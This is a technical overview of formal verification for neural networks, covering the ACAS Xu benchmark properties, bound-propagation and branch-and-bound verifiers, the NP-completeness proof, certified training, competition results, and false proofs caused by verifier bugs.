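# Formal verification of neural network safety properties and the assumptions it depends on

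## What a proof about a neural network claims

Formal verification of a neural network attempts to prove mathematically that the network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can only sample it. Engineers have long used formal verification on computer chips and conventional software, where a proof can follow the program's text branch by branch. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the network will do with a new input. The proofs therefore have to come from other software, and most of the research concerns how to build that software and how far to trust it.

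### A network as a function

A feed-forward network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, f(x). It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the values of the layer before it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants B called biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Most verification work deals with one activation function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If V₁ is the input, layer i computes

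Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, f is a specific mathematical function, and one can prove theorems about it as one can about a polynomial.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) works through a very small network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. Its graph has two straight pieces, one where the first neuron is active and one where the second is. Larger ReLU networks also compute piecewise linear functions, but with far more pieces. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. A proof has to account for all of them, though verifiers have ways to avoid listing them one by one.

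### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers most often test their methods on a set of 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, developed for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) whether to turn. Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained the networks to reproduce the table, as an early prototype of a possible replacement. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

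Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them select the network: the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Five times nine gives the 45. The other five quantities are the inputs:

- ρ, the distance between the aircraft
- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
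- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds

Each network has six hidden layers and returns five scores, one for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship can keep its course. "Weak left" and "weak right" are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns of 3 degrees per second.

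Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third, φ₃, concerns a head-on encounter: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A proof needs numbers for "directly ahead" and "towards". With distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, φ₃ becomes:

for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

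min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear of conflict,

where each y is the score of one advisory. A ψ of 3.10 is almost π, so the intruder is flying very nearly the opposite course. At these speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart are less than a second from meeting in the horizontal plane. The region is thus a thin slice of the encounters that the English sentence brings to mind, and a proof of φ₃ covers that slice and nothing outside it.

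Most properties in the field have this shape. There is a region C of inputs and a condition P on the outputs, and the claim is that f(x) satisfies P for every x in C. An input in C whose output breaks P is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the claim. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the problem compactly as

for every x in C, h(x) > 0,

where h condenses the outputs into a single number that is positive exactly when P is satisfied. For φ₃, h is the "clear of conflict" score minus the smallest of the other four.

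### Local robustness

An aviation engineer can say in numbers what a head-on encounter is. Nobody can do the same for a picture of a cat, so work on image classifiers mostly proves something more modest. Take an input x₀ that the network assigns to class y. The network is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if every input within distance ε of x₀ receives the same class:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class i other than y, f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0.

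Here f_i(x) is the score of class i, and the network picks the class with the highest score. ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single entry, so every pixel value may change by up to ε at the same time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses images of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and an ε of 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

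Definitions of robustness differ slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) has "≥ 0" where the formula above has "> 0", so a tie still counts as robust. Under the more common definition, y is the network's own answer at x₀, so a network can be robust even if that answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues instead use the correct label for y, which requires the network to be right as well as consistent.

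The property can also be defined for ACAS Xu, using the lowest score instead of the highest. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one of the 45 networks. Around the first point, they found a counterexample within radius 0.05 and proved that none exists within radius 0.025, so the advisory there is stable up to some distance between the two.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Much of the literature calls the first two "unsat" and "sat", because the verifier is given the conditions that a counterexample would meet and searches for an input that meets them. "Unsat", short for "unsatisfiable", means that no such input exists.

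A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither quality is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, use "complete" in a stronger sense that also covers false properties. In their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they call PyRAT complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches a true or false answer given enough time.

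A complete verifier can take a very long time to reach an answer. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network and a set of conditions that some input meets exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. Checking a proposed counterexample takes a single run of the network, but no known method can quickly decide in every case whether one exists. Many developers therefore keep soundness, give up completeness and accept that their tool will sometimes answer "unknown".

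### Why a failed search is not a proof

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for these networks because their inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible for images. If each of an image's 3,072 values may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images to test, and the property also covers all the values in between.

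Attack search is a more directed kind of testing. The most common method, projected gradient descent, starts at an input in the region and computes the small change that would most reduce the lead of the correct class. It makes that change, moves back into the region if the change took it outside, and repeats, often from many starting points. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it finds none, the property may still be false, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

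Zhou and colleagues built 26 networks with counterexamples that attacks fail to find. They trained the networks to misclassify particular inputs picked beforehand and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found a counterexample. This left 206 planted counterexamples, each inside the region being checked. All of the corresponding properties are false, so anyone who treated a failed attack as a proof would be wrong about every one.

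Szász and colleagues point out that an attack search that reports "holds" whenever it finds no violation is complete, because it never misses a true property, but it isn't sound. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, works much like this. It spreads sample points over the region, runs optimisers from the most promising ones, and answers "holds" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu benchmark, SobolBox answered 157 of 186 questions and the judges penalised none of the answers. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, they penalised two of 21. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so SobolBox finished that benchmark below zero. A good search is often right, but its user cannot tell which of its "holds" answers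 are wrong.

### The ten properties as a standard test

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced, handled networks with 300. The table lists their ten properties in shortened form, with the number of networks they tried each one on.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
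| φ₁ | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out |
| φ₂ | Same as φ₁ | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| φ₃ | Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| φ₄ | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower than ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Holds |
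| φ₆ | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |
| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| φ₉ | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Holds |
| φ₁₀ | Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |

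The counterexample to φ₈ was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. There was no such plan for the 35 violations of φ₂. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable.

The paper by Katz and colleagues has 1,327 citations in Scopus, and its networks and properties became the field's standard test, which is still in use. The 2026 competition applied the first four properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours on φ₆ alone. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers answered all 186 questions and found that the property holds in 139 and is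 violated in 47.

In the competition, a tool that reports "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the judges check by running the network on it. A "holds" verdict is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### From "holds" to "safe"

Soundness is primarily a property of an algorithm on paper. Katz and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound, but their program used floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They added checks on the accumulated error but stated that these do not guarantee soundness. A user who concludes that a system is safe because the verifier outputs "holds" must therefore trust the arithmetic, along with several other things. Together these form the trusted base of the proof, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to mean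 what it appears to mean but is not established by the proof. For a neural network, the trusted base consists of five assumptions.

1. The verifier's code contains no bug that can produce a false "holds".
2. The verifier's arithmetic is exact, or its rounding errors can never turn a false property into a proved one.
3. The deployed network, with its own precision, order of operations and hardware, satisfies the property whenever the idealised network in the proof, which computes with exact real numbers, does.
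4. The property, with its particular region and its particular condition on the outputs, captures what people mean by safe behaviour.
5. The model of the surroundings, from the sensors that supply the inputs to the physical process that the outputs steer, is correct.

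## How a verifier bounds the outputs and searches the remaining cases

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand, and the work takes the same steps that a verifier carries out on a network with millions of neurons. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the largest value y can take is 2, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 1. A verifier is not given this maximum, so it computes an upper limit on y that may be above the maximum but is never below it. If the limit is 2.5 or less, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier can try to compute a lower limit, or divide the inputs into cases and compute a limit for each.

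Below, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ stand for the values that enter the two ReLUs.

### Interval bounds

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper bound. In this network, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4.

The same rule works for any layer. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of its input and each negative weight by the lowest value of its input, then adds the products and the bias. Swapping "highest" and "lowest" gives the lower limit. Bounding the whole network this way takes little more computation than running it twice.

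However, a limit of 4 is too loose to prove this property. Reaching 4 would require both h₁ and h₂ to equal 2, which is impossible because the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1. Interval propagation doesn't rule this case out because it tracks only the range of each number, not their shared dependence on x₂. In a deep network, this loss of information occurs at every layer, and the ranges can soon become too wide to prove anything.

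### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation preserves the link by writing each limit as a formula in the inputs. ReLU itself is not linear, but if z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its graph lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the range −2 to 2, this line is z/2 + 1. Applied to both neurons, it gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

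The two x₂ terms cancel, as they should, and the limit drops from 4 to 3.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a general procedure called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN also needs a line below the ReLU, and it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. A neuron whose input range does not cross zero is stable and needs no approximation, so only unstable neurons, whose input range includes both signs, introduce error.

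Suppose the verifier is computing an upper bound on a weighted sum c·h of one layer's outputs, where h = ReLU(z), z = Wv + b, and v contains the previous layer's outputs.

1. Replace each unstable hᵢ by its upper line if the weight cᵢ is positive and by its lower line if cᵢ is negative. This gives c·h ≤ d·z + e for some new weights d and constant e.
2. Substitute z = Wv + b. The limit becomes (dW)·v + d·b + e, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
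3. Repeat until only the inputs remain, in the form Λ·x + k.
4. If every input may differ from x₀ by at most ε, the largest value of that expression is Λ·x₀ + ε‖Λ‖₁ + k, where ‖Λ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of Λ.

In the example, Λ = (1, 0), x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and k = 2 again give 3. The lines in step 1 require l and u for each hidden neuron. CROWN computes them by treating each neuron in turn as the output, starting from the first layer. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN produced a guaranteed limit for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, a closely related method from ETH Zurich, also gives each neuron one lower and one upper line.

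The choice of α affects the lower limit. With slope α in both lower lines, the example gives y ≥ 2αx₁ ≥ −2α. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one, which is 1/2 here, so its limit is −1. A slope of 0 gives a limit of 0, which is the exact minimum. CROWN allows a different slope for each neuron, and its successor α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the best final limit. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the result is sound whenever the search stops.

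### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set in which each value equals a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols that each vary freely between −1 and 1. The two inputs need one symbol each, so x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Applying a layer's weights and biases to a zonotope produces another zonotope without approximation, which gives z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂.

A ReLU does not preserve the form. The usual remedy encloses its graph in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position within the band. For an unstable neuron with slope λ = u/(u − l), the output becomes

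h = λz + μ + μe, where μ = −λl/2 and e is the new symbol.

Both neurons in the example have λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, so

y = e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit equals CROWN's. The lower one is worse than the best choice of α can achieve, because the two edges of the band have to be parallel. On the other hand, a single forward pass yields a range for every neuron, along with a description of how the outputs vary together, which helps when a property compares several of them.

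PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes. nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear inequalities between the symbols. These inequalities let a verifier cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches from inactive to active. According to NNV's entry in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, this lets NNV construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, whereas most tools return a single counterexample.

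### Splitting into cases

None of these limits reaches 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". It can instead pick an unstable neuron and treat its two states separately. The ReLU is a straight line in each state, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate that neuron.

| Case | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | y = h₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split again |
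| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but there are only three cases because the verifier proved the first without splitting it further.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps a list of open cases, computes a bound on the output for each, closes those where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest. If it finds a counterexample, it stops and returns "violated". The method is complete for ReLU networks because, once every neuron in a case is known to be active or inactive, the network is linear there and standard methods can find its exact maximum.

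A split also tells the verifier something about the inputs. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ cannot be positive. Plain bound propagation ignores this and still lets x₁ go up to 1. β-CROWN uses the extra information by subtracting multiples of the two expressions. Since neither z₁ nor z₂ is positive in this case,

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

and β₁ = β₂ = 1/2 makes the right-hand side exactly 0. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid limit, and gradient ascent can look for the best one. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competitions of 2025 and 2026, combines the two searches and bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

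The number of cases the search needs depends heavily on the order of the splits. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes one strategy, for a verifier called BaBSB, which computes quick limits for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest result. A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, CROWN's limits prove the property if the verifier divides x₁ at 0 and 0.5, which gives limits of 4/3, 1.8 and 2.4 for the three ranges. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, and badly for images with thousands. PyRAT therefore splits inputs in small problems and neurons in larger ReLU networks.

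A verifier can also save work by discarding part of a case before splitting it. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes regions that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the hidden neurons' ranges. On a set of problems about the stability of neural network controllers, it could reduce both problem size and running time by more than half.

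### Mixed-integer programming

The same search can also be left to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, give the standard translation of a ReLU. For the first neuron of the example it reads

h₁ − s₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ ≥ 0, s₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ 2(1 − a₁), s₁ ≤ 2a₁,

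where a₁ is either 0 or 1. If a₁ = 0, then s₁ must be 0 and h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, so the neuron is active. If a₁ = 1, then h₁ must be 0 and the neuron is inactive. The 2s come from the interval limits on z₁. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then maximise y subject to these conditions and the matching ones for the second neuron.

Optimisers begin by letting a₁ take any value between 0 and 1. Replacing s₁ with h₁ − z₁ and adding the last two inequalities removes a₁ and leaves h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1. This is the line CROWN uses, so the relaxed program gives the same limit of 3. The optimiser must then branch on a₁ and a₂ much as before. Better limits on the hidden neurons therefore also make the program easier to solve. For this reason, on smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes those limits with α-CROWN and uses a mixed-integer solver for the rest.

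### Reluplex and satisfiability solvers

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier used to check the ten ACAS Xu properties, is based on a different approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for a particular kind of mathematics. For Reluplex, that mathematics is linear inequalities, and the procedure is the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives each ReLU a variable for its input z and another for its output h, and temporarily allows values that violate h = max(0, z).

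In one possible run on the example, Reluplex looks for a counterexample with y ≥ 2.5, starting with every variable at 0. To repair y, it sets h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. Now h₁ no longer matches z₁, which is still 0. Raising z₁ to 2 forces x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes z₂ = 0, so h₂ should also be 0. Correcting h₂ lowers y to 2, and the repairs start again. After repairing the ReLU between z₂ and h₂ five times, Reluplex splits on it. If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = h₁, which cannot exceed 2. If z₂ ≥ 0, a further split on z₁ leads to a contradiction in both halves, so no counterexample exists.

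Delaying the splits saved much work. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed the state of all the others. For φ₃, the property about head-on encounters, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, and the maximum nesting depth averaged 22 levels. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once when it finds a contradiction. For example, if the contradiction arises from the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three together.

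General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex at the time. On eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each, two of the four SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on every question that required splitting cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Marabou has since replaced Reluplex and also handles sigmoid activations and max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines the logical search of an SMT solver, including learning from contradictions, with bounds of the kind described above.

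### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split can double the number of cases, so ten more unstable neurons multiply the worst-case number by about a thousand. Because the verification problem is NP-complete, better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate this exponential growth in the worst case.

An instance of 3-SAT, the logic problem that the proof encodes as a network, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and the whole clause is

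1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all m clauses, and the sum reaches m exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m could also quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT quickly in every case.

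One difficulty remains: a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these by adding the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input and requiring it to lie between 0 and a tiny ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that this fails. At x = 2ε the expression is 0, so the network accepts an input that is neither true nor false. In fact it accepts every x from 0 to 1. They replaced the expression with

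ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that every violated property has a counterexample that is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that some counterexample can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program. If a linear program has a solution, it has one that is short to write down, so the theorem still holds with the corrected proof.

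The repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the rest of it is. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition draw on these ideas. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT instances, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks. Half of the instances have a solution, and the benchmark's designer knows which, so wrong answers can be detected. The other, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. For example, one can replace a value z with ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t, which always equals z, and choose t in the middle of z's range. The rewrite doesn't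 change whether the property holds, but it makes the proof take longer, so verification time depends partly on how a network represents its function.

### Tighter relaxations

Better relaxations could reduce the need for splits. In the example, no better choice of line for either neuron would help, because z/2 + 1 is already the lowest line above the ReLU between −2 and 2. The loss comes from treating the neurons separately. If z₁ and z₂ were independent, the pair could lie anywhere in a square with corners at (±2, ±2). Since both come from x₁ and x₂, the pair actually stays within a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Over the diamond, a single joint bound is valid:

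h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This proves the property without a split and gives the exact maximum. Several verifiers add such joint constraints, but a layer with thousands of neurons has a huge number of possible groups, and each constraint adds computation time.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ℓ₂ robustness, which limits the overall length of a perturbation instead of the change in each pixel. The permitted inputs then form a ball. In n dimensions, the corners of a box around that ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 55 times as far for an image of 3,072 numbers. Semidefinite programs, which can express conditions on products of variables, follow the ball's shape much more closely, but they become prohibitively slow above about 10,000 neurons, while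 linear bound propagation scales to millions.

The new method combines the two. It tracks how each layer's weights rotate and stretch the set of possible values, and replaces the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. On five networks for small images of digits and objects, Chiu and colleagues improved verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly, by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. Adding branch and bound raised the gain to between 27% and 63.5%. The networks were trained without Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast the output can change. An earlier version of the method depended on it.

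Another approach starts from an exact description of the ReLU. A neuron with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0, and h(h − z) = 0. A linear program cannot express the last condition because it multiplies variables together. The products between the quantities h and h − z across the network can instead be arranged in a matrix whose entries are treated as new variables. The standard semidefinite relaxation requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every true matrix of products is. A doubly non-negative program also requires every entry to be non-negative, which must hold because none of the quantities being multiplied is negative.

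In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compare the two using the pair of neurons from this section, and find that the extra condition leaves a strictly smaller set of possible values. They also tested a faster way of solving these programs on random networks. With two inputs and ten hidden neurons, its result matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation often left a large gap.

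The method is hard to scale. The usual solver for doubly non-negative programs ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The faster solver can stop at a local optimum, which gives no guarantee. Confirming that no better solution exists takes a further computation, which in these experiments was as large as the original problem. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation would be exact as often on larger, trained networks.

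### Training networks to be verifiable

One can train a network to be easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies its training images correctly. Certified training computes an upper bound on the network's error anywhere within distance ε of each image and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Interval propagation gives loose bounds, but it is a common choice because it is fast and the bound must be recomputed at every training step.

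For the two-ReLU network, interval propagation gives a maximum of 4, although the true maximum is 2, so certified training would penalise the network as if its output could reach 4. This discourages weights whose effects cancel, even where the cancellation helps the network classify well. Many recent methods reduce this effect by combining two penalties, one based on the interval bound and one on the worst perturbation an attack can find.

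Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with such a mixture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust on 66.04%. For a network with the same architecture trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Networks trained without regard to robustness routinely exceed 90% on this dataset, so training for provable robustness considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the reduction grows with ε.

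A wider version of the network for ε = 2/255 had higher accuracy on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but the share of images proved robust fell to 60.28%. This drop may reflect the limits of the verifier rather than a less robust network. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 14.33% of them, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%.

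### What current tools can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition give a fair picture of the range that researchers now attempt.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for 100 classes of small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators joined to a network that checks the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
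| VGG-16, a classifier for full-size photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. Some of the VGG-16 questions let a single pixel change, while others let all of them change. The transformers are tiny, but their designers still had to cut them to two or three layers and replace one standard component so that verifiers could handle them. Transformers multiply computed values by one another and use functions other than ReLU, and each of these operations needs its own upper and lower bounds. A larger ε also makes any network harder to verify, because more neurons become unstable and the lines bounding each one lie further from its true output.

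The competition's questions are also a selected sample, so the results don't give a success rate for arbitrary networks and properties. For the transformers, the designers dropped images that a simple bound could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept ε at 1/255. The results do indicate how much the case search adds. SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and CROWN-style bounds, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although α,β-CROWN also had a GPU.

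König tested eight complete verifiers, dating from 2022 or earlier, with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. The tests took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the three GPU-based tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 questions, but only 948 were solved by all three. On digit classifiers with sigmoid activations, the two tools that could handle them together solved 307 of 600 questions, and on ReLU networks with max pooling, the three tools together solved 128 of 400. No verifier was best throughout, so someone with a new network may have to try several. König adds that even leading verifiers sometimes give different answers to the same question.

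## Wrong verdicts caused by bugs in verifiers

When two verifiers return opposite results for the same query, at least one is wrong, and running the network on the proposed counterexample usually shows which. A wrong "holds" result is more dangerous when nobody finds a counterexample, because it looks exactly like a correct proof.

A soundness theorem doesn't rule out bugs that cause wrong verdicts, because it doesn't cover the verifier's code. A programmer can write code that misreads a layer's settings, skips a case in a search or misinterprets another program's output.

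### Why a false "holds" can go unnoticed

Zhou and colleagues point out that false proofs are hardest to recognise on difficult questions. If one tool proves a property that every other tool leaves open and no attack refutes, nobody knows the right answer, so the result may reflect a real advance or a bug.

Benchmark designers can unintentionally make false proofs harder to notice. They tend to remove easy properties, including those for which a quick attack finds a counterexample, but these would expose a verifier that wrongly answers "holds". The α,β-CROWN team filtered its vision-transformer benchmark this way and warns, in its entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues, that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In its benchmark of 100-class image classifiers, the team deliberately kept some violated properties, about 18% of the total, to catch such errors.

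### How the competition treats wrong answers

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. An "unknown", a crash or a timeout scores zero. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample settles the question, and the judges use only its input and ignore the output the tool reported.

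The penalty is weaker than it looks because the judges rescale the points for each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100 and any tool with a negative total scores 0. A tool can therefore lose only what it would have earned on a benchmark, however many errors it makes there. In 2026, the judges counted 94 errors by NeuralSAT, 86 on a sentence-classification benchmark called safeNLP and eight on another, but it still came fourth of 13. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third.

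### Marabou and the vision transformers

In 2023, Marabou reported verifying 100% of the vision-transformer benchmark. No other entrant found a counterexample to any property in the benchmark, so none could refute these answers. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's results were unsound.

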